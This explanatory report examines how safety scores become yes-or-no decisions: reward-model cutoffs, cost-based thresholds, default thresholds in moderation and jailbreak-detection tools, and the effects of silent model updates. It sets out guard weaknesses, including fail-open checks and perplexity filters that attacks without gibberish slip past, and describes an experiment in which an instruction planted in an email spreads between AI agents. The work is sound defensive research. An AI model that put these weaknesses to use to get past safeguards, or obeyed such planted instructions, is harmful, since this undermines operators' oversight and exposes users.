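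A reward cutoff can also fail to block unsafe outputs when both responses in a training pair are unsafe. Suppose a prompt asks for help with stalking someone, and both responses provide it, one in less detail. People choose the less detailed response, and training raises its reward relative to the other. Both rewards can still end up well above the cutoff, because the comparison doesn't record that both responses should have been blocked.

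There is still demand for such a cutoff. Peng and colleagues say that comparable scores would allow "a unified score threshold to filter out unacceptable responses" in deployment. Popular leaderboards are little help in choosing a reward model for this. RewardBench, for example, tests whether a model correctly ranks responses to the same prompt, so adding any c(x) to a model's scores would not change its result.

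### How trained reward models behave

The training data don't determine c(x), but a trained network still has a particular level for each prompt, and these levels may be sensible. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested whether the levels at least follow a pattern by trying to predict, from the prompt alone, the average reward a language model's answers would receive.

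The researchers took 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five language models answered every prompt 32 times, and three reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scored the answers. The researchers used an off-the-shelf embedding model to represent the meaning of each prompt as a list of 1,024 numbers. They then fitted a linear formula on half the prompts and tested it on the other half.

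For one reward model, OpenAssistant-RM, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation in average rewards (an R² of 0.46 to 0.59), depending on the language model. They could not have done this if the reward levels were pure noise. The researchers speculate that seeing many prompts but only a few responses to each may push reward models towards one scale for all prompts.

The results were weaker for the other two reward models, with an R² of 0.29 to 0.45 for one and 0.22 to 0.44 for the other. Part of the success came from telling categories apart. Within mathematics, the R² for OpenAssistant-RM was only 0.19 to 0.34. For the other two models, it was mostly close to 0 and once as low as −0.21, which is worse than guessing the mean.

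Levels can be predictable without being meaningful. Suppose a reward model adds 4 to every answer about code for no good reason. A formula that distinguishes prompts about code from other prompts would easily predict this bonus, and its R² would rise. The experiment therefore shows that the levels follow a pattern, but either arbitrary bonuses or a shared scale of quality could produce that result.

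Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions for routing, where this ambiguity does no harm. For each prompt, their router predicts every language model's reward, subtracts a penalty for the model's cost, and picks the model with the highest result. If the predictions are 4.0 for a large model and 3.7 for a small one, adding 10 to both doesn't change the choice. With two of the three reward models, the router achieved better trade-offs between reward and cost than a rule that knew each prompt's category and picked the model with the best record in that category. This is good evidence that the predicted differences between models are useful, but it can't validate a cutoff.

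*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested the levels more directly by using raw rewards to select responses from many prompts at once. It used six reward models, three trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings. The main pool had 378 prompts with four responses each, and human annotators had rated every response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each reward model, the study kept the 30% of responses with the highest rewards.

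Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.83, and perfect selection 3.73. Selecting by raw reward gave 3.20 to 3.33, roughly 40% to 55% of the possible improvement. Subtracting each prompt's reward level, estimated from 12 other responses to it, couldn't change the ranking of responses to any one prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops were for models trained on pairwise preferences, so even levels that the training loss didn't constrain contained useful information about quality.

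On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores, but almost none of the variation in human ratings. The models consistently scored responses to some prompts higher than responses to others, while people on average rated them about the same.

A fixed reward cutoff can keep a different share of responses when the dataset changes. A cutoff that kept 30% of responses in one half of the first dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of this increase may be justified, because HelpSteer2 has different responses, raters and rating instructions. In a separate test with a cutoff chosen to limit poor responses, the share of accepted responses with ratings below 2 stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models. A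 reward cutoff can therefore work reasonably well on similar data, and sometimes on other data, but the training method doesn't guarantee it.

This is encouraging for someone who wants to improve a training set and can tolerate some poor responses, although a preliminary experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference in the models trained on the selected data. It is much weaker evidence about safety. Their main tests measured helpfulness, and a helpful response can also be harmful, such as clear instructions for opening a neighbour's lock. Hasanaliyev and colleagues predicted averages over 32 answers to ordinary prompts, whereas a safety filter has to judge a single answer, often to an unusual prompt. An attacker can also try many prompts, including ones for which the reward model happens to give generally high scores. None of these experiments measured how many harmful responses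 a cutoff would let through.

### Reward models with an absolute scale

Comparisons within one prompt don't set the absolute level of the scores, so developers need other information, most simply a label for each response. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers marked correct or incorrect and output the probability that an answer is correct. Adding a constant to the scores would make these predictions worse, so training also sets the scores' level. The probability can still be wrong on new data.

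Ratings work in a similar way. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with three versions of a loss, all of which penalised errors in the reward differences between responses to the same prompt. The first version also pulled each prompt's average reward towards its average human rating, the second pulled it towards the average rating of another, randomly chosen prompt, and the third did not constrain it.

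With the larger of the two models, the version with correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version with free averages. The gain is small on a scale from 0 to 4, but it appeared in all five pairs of training runs. The version with free averages ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so someone who chose between the two on a conventional leaderboard would have picked the worse model for filtering a dataset.

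Another option is to have people compare responses to different prompts, such as a recipe and a tax answer. The two constants then no longer cancel, and enough such comparisons would put responses to all prompts on one scale. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how quality varies, comparisons across prompts give more accurate labels, because the differences in quality are larger on average and so easier to see.

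People may not know what it means for a recipe to be better than a tax answer. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using existing reward models instead of human annotators. If those models had learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, the new model would learn their arbitrary constants from their judgements across prompts.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a way to give a reward of 0 a meaning without comparing prompts. Labellers can choose one of the responses or reject them all, and the method sets the reward for rejecting them all to 0. When there is only one response, a reward of 2 then means that 88% of labellers would accept it. The method assumes that people's tolerance varies with the prompt, so a positive reward means "good enough for this request". A cutoff at 0 makes sense for deciding whether a response is good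 enough, but two responses with a reward of 2 are not necessarily equally good or equally safe.

Developers can also use a reward model that judges whether a response satisfies one stated principle. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) criticises Bradley–Terry scores as "not globally calibrated across prompts", giving the example of a score of −14.5, which is meaningful only next to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The paper's own reward model, developed at NVIDIA, receives a prompt, a response and a principle such as "accuracy of information". Its reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No), where "Yes" means that the response satisfies the principle. A reward of 0 means that the model assigns both answers the same probability, and a reward of 2 means that it assigns "Yes" about seven times the probability of "No".

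To create the training data, a language model extracted principles from human annotators' written feedback and recorded a yes or no for whether the response satisfied each one. Filtering removed principles that a response only partly satisfied, and kept only those for which all the response's annotators had mentioned something similar. This reduced about 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. A majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted principle and answer in 88.9% of the 126 examples checked.

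The model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, compared with 78.5% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data. But RM-Bench and the other two tests that Wang and colleagues used check only whether the better of two responses gets the higher reward. The results show that yes-or-no questions can improve rankings, but not that responses with a reward above 0 usually satisfy the principle, as a cutoff at 0 would require. The reward also depends on the probabilities of two words, so it has the same weaknesses as the guard-model scores described earlier.

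*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward with a probability for each grade from 1 to 9. The probability that one response beats another is the chance that a grade drawn from the first response's distribution is higher than a grade drawn from the second's. The distribution can show that the model is uncertain or that a response divides opinion, but a downstream system that stores only the average grade loses this information.

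Training a reward model on preferences alone doesn't make its scores absolute, even on a scale from 1 to 9. Chen and colleagues show that their basic training method pushes the chosen response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1. If both responses are excellent, the training still pushes the slightly worse one down. They therefore added labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" and trained the model to score responses with those labels in the ranges 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, respectively.

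The labels cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. In another test, experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses, and the model with labels mostly scored the good ones 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3. This is better evidence for an absolute scale than a pairwise test, but it leaves out borderline responses, for which the position of a cutoff matters most. For general data, an AI produced the labels and people made simple corrections. Chen and colleagues suspect that errors in these labels explain why some of their other results did not improve.

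To label real conversations, Peng and colleagues used a language model to sort what users wrote after each response into levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). They then trained a reward model on about 186,000 examples, with the expected level as its score. On 948 held-out conversations, this score separated satisfied from dissatisfied users much better than conventional reward models did, but the comparison favours their model because the test labels came from essentially the same process as the training labels. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used Peng's model to select responses from their main pool, the average rating was 3.24, within the range of the six other models.

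User satisfaction is also a risky basis for a safety score, because people who ask for something dangerous are often dissatisfied when a chatbot refuses. Peng and colleagues looked for justified refusals that had received negative feedback and corrected the feedback on 572 of them, about 0.3% of the data. With the corrections, the smaller of their two models scored the refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without them.

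## How thresholds are chosen and why they do not transfer

A calibrated score gives the probability that an item is harmful, but someone still has to choose how high that probability must be before a downstream system acts. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A chatbot that refuses a harmless chemistry question annoys a student, whereas one that answers a dangerous question may help someone make a weapon. Every threshold trades one kind of mistake against the other, even if nobody thought about them when choosing it.

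### Working out a threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the item is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FA. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

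(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The system should then flag many items that are probably harmless, because catching one harmful item makes up for 20 false alarms. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general formula that also allows for losses from correct decisions. Under that formula too, a bank can reasonably decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

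A probability threshold of 0.5 is right only if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Elkan points out that standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally, so the classifiers they produce implicitly use 0.5.

The rule requires a probability that is correct for the system's own traffic. If a score was calibrated on data that was half harmful, as Perspective's was, the threshold needs the base-rate correction described earlier. When 2% of traffic is harmful, the odds of harm before seeing the score are 2 to 98. Reaching odds of 1 to 20 requires multiplying them by 2.45, which corresponds to a score of 2.45/3.45, or 0.71. The same calculation gives the other values in this table.

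| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Probability threshold | Score threshold at 20% prevalence | At 2% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

With a cost ratio of 20, the right score threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.98 as prevalence falls from 20% to 0.1%, even though the model and the costs stay the same.

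The harm an error does also depends on what the system does with a flagged item. Deleting a harmless comment is worse than asking its author to reconsider it, so deletion needs a higher threshold. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) make the same point about medicine, where invasive surgery typically requires a higher risk of disease than a scan does. They add that false alarms do more harm in health systems with long waiting lists, because they delay treatment for people who need it. False alarms similarly delay the review of harmful content when a moderation team has a long queue.

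The right threshold can differ from one item to the next. In Elkan's example of card payments, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. Similarly, a guard model may use one "unsafe" score for both insults and weapon instructions. Missing weapon instructions is far worse than missing an insult, but a program that receives only the score has to use the same threshold for both.

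Wynants and colleagues show how much a threshold based on the harm from each kind of error can differ from one fitted to data. Their example is a model that estimates a patient's risk of ovarian cancer. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness, which they put at 95% for missed cancers, 15% for detected cancers and 5% for healthy patients who have unnecessary surgery. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80 percentage points and a false alarm adds 5, which gives a threshold of 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. The threshold that produces the fewest errors on their data is 31%.

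In that dataset, 41% of patients had cancer. Among 1,000 such patients, raising the threshold from 6% to 31% would avoid about 140 false alarms but miss about 41 more cancers. By the researchers' estimates of harm, the additional missed cancers would do more than four times as much harm as the avoided false alarms.

The rule's weak point is that the costs are often guesses. Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that reliable figures are rarely available and may not apply in another place or year. They suggest the simpler question of how many false alarms people would accept to find one real case. If the answer is 16, the threshold is 1/17, or about 6%. People will give different answers, so the researchers recommend reporting a model's results at several thresholds. They also argue that a threshold isn't part of the model, because the same model can serve several decisions.

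### Where default thresholds come from

Software usually comes with a default threshold, and the documentation seldom mentions the consequences of errors. Coral, an open-source comment system, has a plugin that scores comments with Perspective and rejects those above a default of 0.8. Its configuration guide doesn't give the data or reasoning behind that number. In another Coral guide, the user can revise the comment, and a moderator reviews it if it still scores too high. A false alarm then takes a few seconds of a moderator's time, whereas under the plugin's default it blocks a legitimate comment, so the two procedures would normally need different thresholds.

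The forum software Discourse also has a plugin for Perspective. Discourse's *Google Perspective API* describes the default thresholds as "reasonably high" and suggests about 0.85 for warning users before they post and 0.9 for alerting moderators. This at least gives the milder action the lower threshold. The guide advises administrators to test sentences in Perspective's online demo, which shows how individual sentences score but not how many of the forum's own posts would score above 0.9. In *Discourse Perspective plugin*, the plugin's developer, Guan, also uses 0.85 in database queries that list a forum's most toxic users and categories, and cites no data for the choice.

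Running the cost rule backwards shows what such a default assumes. If Perspective's scores were calibrated as intended and 2% of a site's comments were toxic, a threshold of 0.8 would be right for operators who consider a miss about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.5 the ratio would be 49, and at 0.9 about 5. On a site where 20% of comments are toxic, 0.8 implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.9 implies that a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss. Operators who use the same threshold on these two sites are therefore weighing the mistakes differently, though they may not intend to.

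Researchers who use Perspective generally choose a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, and some people apply these values to other models too. One study carried a cut-off of 0.6 over from Perspective to Detoxify. In a GitHub discussion, someone asked whether Detoxify users should adopt the 0.7 associated with Perspective and social science. The reply called 0.7 a good starting point and added that the value would vary with the use and the tolerance for each kind of mistake. This is sensible general advice, but it doesn't establish that a threshold of 0.7 flags similar comments in both models.

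Evaluations of guard models often use a threshold of 0.5 for every model. Lek and colleagues did so in their comparison of guards, explaining that developers often don't know the prevalence they would need to choose a better value. A shared threshold makes the comparison simple, but a guard can score poorly because of the scale of its scores. They also measured ranking with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. On one set of chatbot responses, the smallest version of Google's guard ShieldGemma had an area of 0.91 but an F1 of only 0.26 at 0.5, so some other threshold must give a much higher F1. Someone who read only the F1 scores would conclude that the guard could hardly recognise harmful responses.

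OpenAI's open-source guardrail library includes a detector for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. Developers must set the detector's threshold themselves, but the sample configuration in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* uses 0.7, which a busy developer may well copy. The page doesn't explain this number, and none of its benchmark results for four models are at 0.7.

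The benchmark contains 4,000 conversations, half of them jailbreaks. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, the detector had a precision of 96.8% when it caught 90% of the attacks, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 3%. If only 2% of conversations were attacks, the same detector would have a precision of about 38%.

Raising the threshold would not solve this either. OpenAI lists the default model's detection rate as 0.000 at a 1% false-alarm rate. This is probably because the model writes its confidence as a number and uses only a few different values, so many harmless and harmful conversations share the same top score and no threshold can separate them. Developers can set the threshold to any value from 0 to 1, but their control is much less precise than that range implies.

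The defaults in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit look far more precise. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two checks based on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. One divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79. The other looks for strings of gibberish that attackers add to the start or end of a prompt, and flags a perplexity above 1845.65.

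Both numbers come from particular collections of prompts. NVIDIA combined several public datasets and found that the jailbreaks had an average length-to-perplexity ratio of 89.79. That average is not a reason to set the threshold there. On the same data, a threshold of 89.79 catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of other prompts. In the earlier example with 10,000 requests, 200 of them harmful, these rates would produce about 790 flags, of which 62, or 8%, would be correct.

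The value 1845.65 is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 prompts generated with one attack method, so it catches 49 of the 50 by construction. Its false-alarm rate on the combined dataset was only 0.04%, but an attacker who uses another method may not produce gibberish at all. NVIDIA explains where the numbers come from and reports finding mislabelled examples in the dataset. It also warns that both checks are for English only and will produce many more false alarms on other languages and on computer code. But those warnings are on a different page from its tutorial, *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, which has developers paste the same two numbers into their own configuration.

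### Thresholds set by the number of false alarms

Many teams choose a threshold by limiting false alarms rather than estimating costs. They score a sample of harmless items, decide what share they are willing to flag, and set the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds. The method works even for uncalibrated scores, and a moderation team can easily convert the limit into hours of work. But the limit holds only if future harmless items get scores like those in the sample.

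Weng and colleagues tested this with the same seven models whose scores had varied so much with the wording of the prompt. For each model, they reused the prompt and score correction already fitted on 8,109 training examples from UnsafeBench, a benchmark for image classifiers. On the same examples, they set the threshold that caught the most unsafe images while flagging at most 5% of the safe ones. They then tested the models, with these settings unchanged, on UnsafeBench's test data and on HoliSafe-Bench, whose inputs combine an image with a text request.

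| Average over seven models | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 5.1% | 28.3% |
| Other benchmark | 19.5% | 44.8% |

On new images from the same benchmark, the thresholds worked almost exactly as planned. On the other benchmark, they flagged safe inputs nearly four times as often. The false-alarm rate also varied widely between models, from 0.6% for Llama 3.2 to 31.2% for Gemma 3, but Llama 3.2 caught only 5.4% of unsafe inputs.

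The false-alarm rate rose because safe inputs in HoliSafe-Bench tended to get higher scores than those in UnsafeBench. Prevalence can't account for the rise, since that rate counts only safe inputs. Unsafe inputs also tended to score higher, which raised the detection rate, but the models had not become better at telling safe and unsafe inputs apart. When Weng and colleagues reset the thresholds of three uncorrected scoring methods to flag exactly 5% of HoliSafe-Bench's safe inputs, average detection rates were only 12% to 21%.

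Correcting the scores did not make the thresholds transfer either. Average false-alarm rates on HoliSafe-Bench were 16.2% to 17.4% without correction, again far above the target. A correction that preserves the order of the scores moves the threshold along with them, so the system flags the same items as before. Weng and colleagues checked this for scores averaged over their 15 prompts and found that none of 127,428 decisions changed.

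In the example with 10,000 requests, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90% led to 670 flagged requests, of which 27% were harmful. Suppose the false-alarm rate rises to 19.5% and the detection rate stays at 90%. The system now flags 1,911 harmless requests and 180 harmful ones, so only 8.6% of the 2,091 flagged requests are harmful. If a moderator needs a minute per flag, the work increases from 11 hours to 35, but the system catches no more harmful requests than before. With the 44.8% detection rate that Weng and colleagues measured, only 4.5% of flagged requests would be harmful.

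A second experiment shows the same failure with AI agents that exchange emails. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a classifier meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between agents. DonkeyRail combines three measures of overlap between an agent's reply and the emails the agent has read into a score between 0 and 1, on the theory that an instruction has to be copied to spread.

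Xiao planted an instruction in an old email telling the agent to add seven to a ticket number, write the result on a separate line and include the instruction in its reply. The reply went to a second agent with a new ticket number, and the second agent's reply went to a third. Xiao counted the first reply as harmful if both later agents did the new sums correctly, which they couldn't do by copying an earlier answer. The instruction spread this way in 19 of 72 attempts with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and in none with GPT-6.1 Sol.

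For each model, Xiao also collected 192 harmless replies for setting the threshold and another 192 for testing it. Each set contained equal numbers of ordinary acknowledgements, quotations, paraphrases and replies that reused a template. The user had explicitly asked for the quoting and reuse. The test set used the same four tasks, but with new request templates and differently formatted source emails.

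Xiao's rule put the threshold just above the fourth-highest score in the first set, which allows at most three false alarms. There were none, because the four highest scores were tied.

| | Default threshold of 0.5 | Threshold set on harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught, Luna | 11 of 19 | 1 of 19 |
| New harmless replies flagged, Luna | 70 of 192 | 15 of 192 |
| New harmless replies flagged, Sol | 98 of 192 | 69 of 192 |

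The new threshold missed almost every harmful reply and still flagged 8% of Luna's harmless replies and 36% of Sol's. Someone who had seen only the first set, which had zero false alarms in 192 replies, might have expected few false alarms elsewhere. If those replies had been independent, that result would normally suggest a true false-alarm rate below about 1.6%. But they came from only 24 request templates, and Xiao had chosen the threshold to keep false alarms in that set low.

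Xiao changed the templates and the email formats together, so the experiment can't show which change caused the failure. In an earlier test where both sets shared templates, the rule produced no false alarms on the test set, but it also missed all 13 harmful replies. This suggests the false-alarm limit can hold when the new replies closely resemble the old ones.

The results at a threshold of 0.5 help explain why a false-alarm rate is hard to carry over to another setting. With Luna, the classifier flagged none of the 48 acknowledgements and 2 of the 48 paraphrases, but 37 quotations and 31 replies that reused a template. The overall rate of 36% is an average over these four tasks. In an office where nine out of ten replies are acknowledgements and the rest are evenly split between the other tasks, the same threshold would flag only about 5%. In a legal department where most replies quote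 documents, it might flag most of them.

DonkeyRail also has a more basic problem, because copying is neither necessary for an attack nor evidence of one. Every completed quotation and template reply scored above 0.5, while 8 of Luna's 19 harmful replies scored below it. No threshold can fix a score that often ranks harmless items above harmful ones. Xiao's experiment is therefore less representative of good guard models than Weng's experiment, in which the models at least ranked inputs reasonably well on the first benchmark.

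Xiao found a further error in how DonkeyRail's developers reported their results. For all 21 versions of the classifier, the software estimated the rates at a threshold by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points instead of counting flagged items. For one version, this gave a false-alarm rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5. Xiao counted 23 false alarms among 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%. Anyone who chose a threshold from the published rates would have rejected 0.5, even though it worked well on that data.

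Thresholds do sometimes transfer. In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2026) built a detector that reads a language model's internal activity, and chose two thresholds using 64 harmful and 256 safe prompts, plus the same numbers of conversations. The first threshold made the fewest mistakes on these examples, and the second was just lenient enough to flag none of the safe ones. On eight other datasets, with detectors for six language models, the first flagged 3% of safe inputs on average and the second 1%.

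Detection transferred less well. The threshold with the fewest mistakes classified 97% of new prompts from the original sources correctly, but it caught only 87% of the harmful inputs in the other datasets. For Koala, the weakest of the six models, it caught 53%. The detector for another model, Qwen, flagged 19% of the safe prompts in one dataset, which the averages don't show. The lenient threshold flagged 1% there. Wei and colleagues' results are encouraging, but a team couldn't have known in advance for which model and dataset the detector would perform poorly.

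### What a yes or no leaves out

Reducing a score to a yes-or-no flag discards information even when the threshold is right. In the first example, the threshold was 0.71, for a prevalence of 2% and a miss counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A request that scores 0.70 has a 4.5% probability of being harmful and gets through. One that scores 0.72 is only slightly more likely to be harmful, at 5.0%, but gets flagged. A request that scores 0.99 gets the same flag, although its probability is 67%. A moderator who receives only the flags can't tell which of the two flagged requests to open first.

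A downstream system also can't combine yes-or-no results as well as it can combine scores. Suppose two detectors, both calibrated on balanced data, examine independent aspects of the same request, and each gives it a score of 0.65. Alone, each score implies a 3.7% probability of harm, which is below the 4.8% threshold. Together they imply 6.6%, so the system should flag the request. If the detectors pass on only their decisions, the system receives two negative results and has no reason to flag it. Without the scores, it also can't apply a new threshold to old cases when costs or prevalence change.

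Medicine provides some evidence that sharp cut-offs do harm. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) studied how patients' risk of death varied with measurements such as blood pressure and blood sodium. If doctors treat only patients above a round number, those just below it can end up worse off than sicker patients who were treated.

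In three datasets from intensive care at one hospital system, the risk of death rose as sodium climbed above the healthy range, then fell at 150 units, around which treatment with water and electrolytes became more common. Patients above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. The data are observational, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the pattern. Lengerich and colleagues also found that some of these jumps in risk had shrunk over the decades as care improved. The parallel with safety scores is only partial, but a moderation system that reviews everything above 0.8 and nothing below it could easily create a similar gap at 0.79.

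There are still good reasons to apply a threshold to a score. A filter has to either show a message or block it, and Wynants and colleagues accept that risk groups help in emergencies, when there is little time to deliberate. The most information is lost when the yes or no replaces the score instead of accompanying it. In their example, a threshold of 31% would label a woman with a 30% risk of cancer "low-risk", though her doctor might well act differently after seeing the number.

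A yes-or-no result can hide the fact that no score was produced. By default, Coral's plugin skips the toxicity check if Perspective doesn't respond within 300 milliseconds. NVIDIA's jailbreak checks allow a request if the detector is unreachable or returns an error. They log the failure but return no error to the program that made the request, so that program treats the request as if it had scored below the threshold.

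## What happens when the scoring model changes or is withdrawn

A threshold can be right when someone sets it and wrong a month later, even if the traffic stays the same, because the upstream model may have changed. A silent update is a change to the model behind an unchanged name or address. No error appears, because the downstream system sends the same kind of request and gets back a number in the same format. Many silent updates improve the model, but even these can make a downstream system worse.

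### How an improvement can do harm

Sculley and colleagues use the term "unstable data dependency" for an input whose behaviour changes over time, for example because it comes from a model that another team retrains. If such an input was miscalibrated, the system that uses it has probably adapted to the error, so correcting the input without notice will disrupt that system.

For example, a forum might receive 10,000 comments a day, 200 of them toxic. Its toxicity scores are too high, so a comment that scores 0.7 has a 20% probability of being toxic. Vidgen and colleagues found a similar problem with raw Perspective scores on tweets. The moderators try several thresholds and settle on 0.7, which catches most toxic comments and gives them a queue they can handle. This threshold compensates for the inflated scores, even if the moderators have never heard of calibration.

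The vendor then corrects the scale without changing the order of the comments. A comment that used to score 0.7 now scores 0.2, and only comments that are at least 70% likely to be toxic reach the forum's threshold.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged per day | 400 | 60 |
| Toxic comments among them | 150 | 48 |
| Precision | 37.5% | 80% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 24% |

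The vendor's tests would show the same AUROC as before and better calibration. The moderators would see a shorter queue in which most comments deserve attention. But 102 more toxic comments would stay up every day, and the moderators wouldn't notice unless they also checked unflagged comments. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would restore the old results exactly, but someone would first have to know that the scale had changed.

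Sculley and colleagues point out that people often set thresholds by hand, and that updating them across many models is slow and error-prone. They suggest learning each threshold from held-out validation data instead. Learning a threshold this way requires labelled examples, which a forum that copied its threshold from a plugin's settings is unlikely to have.

The damage is harder to undo if the downstream team has trained a second model to correct the first one's scores. Suppose a medical forum finds that harmless comments with anatomical words score too high. Its correction model learns to subtract 0.4 from the scores of such comments, and the forum blocks any comment that still scores above 0.5 after the correction.

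| | Old score | After correction | New score | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 0.75 | 0.35 (allowed) | 0.15 | −0.25 (allowed) |
| Insult with the same words | 0.95 | 0.55 (blocked) | 0.85 | 0.45 (allowed) |

A threshold of 0.5 on the vendor's new scores would separate these two comments without the correction, but the correction now lets the insult through. Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such models a correction cascade. They warn that it can end in an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. Their remedies are to teach the original model to handle the special case or to create a separate model. A forum that gets its scores from a vendor usually can't retrain the vendor's model, so it has only the second option.

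When a system combines several models, improving one of them can make the whole system worse. Suppose two detectors each miss 20 of 100 harmful requests but never the same ones, and the system blocks anything that either detector flags. The system then misses none of them. If a new version of the first detector misses only 10 requests, but the second detector misses those same 10, the system now misses 10.

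### The rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts

Researchers have measured the effects of changes to Perspective. RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model and measure how toxic its own continuations are. The dataset includes Perspective scores for the original text, and a prompt counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

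In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent the same text to Perspective again for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023).

| | Published scores (2020) | New scores (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

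About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, but their own counts give 46%.

The prompts were the same text as in 2020, and only the scoring model had changed. A shift in what people consider toxic can't explain the largest changes. The score for a prompt about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang, whose name includes the local word for cement, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several prompts with unusual or misspelled obscenities rose sharply, one from 0.11 to 0.89. These are extreme cases, but they suggest that the new version was better.

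The fall probably looks larger than it would on ordinary text. Gehman and colleagues chose equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the old scale, although high scores are rare on the web. The top quarter therefore contained an unusually large share of the old model's false alarms. Any new model with different errors would give many of those sentences a lower score, even if it were no more accurate overall. The same can happen in a moderation queue, which consists of items that one model scored highly.

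Perspective's scores for other attributes also changed, by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues measured how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.046 for flirtation, 0.097 for toxicity, 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.189 for threats. A platform with a threshold for each attribute would have had to adjust each one separately.

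As Vidgen and colleagues understood it, Jigsaw had normalised Perspective's scores partly so that thresholds would still work after updates. Normalising on one reference dataset can keep the scale steady for similar text, but it evidently did not for these web sentences.

The update also changed how language models compared with one another. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, gives each model 1,000 of the prompts, collects five continuations per prompt and reports the fraction that Perspective classifies as toxic. Its maintainers scored each model's text around the time they added the model and then kept the result. By April 2023 the leaderboard had 37 models, with scores from different versions of Perspective.

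When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored text at once, less than six months after HELM became public, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because models below it moved up. The most recently added models kept their scores, as expected if the scoring date caused the changes.

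The least toxic models hardly moved in the ranking, so someone choosing among the top few would have made much the same choice. Further down, the models' scores were so close that small changes could reorder them. After the rescoring, only 1.8 percentage points separated 17th place from 34th.

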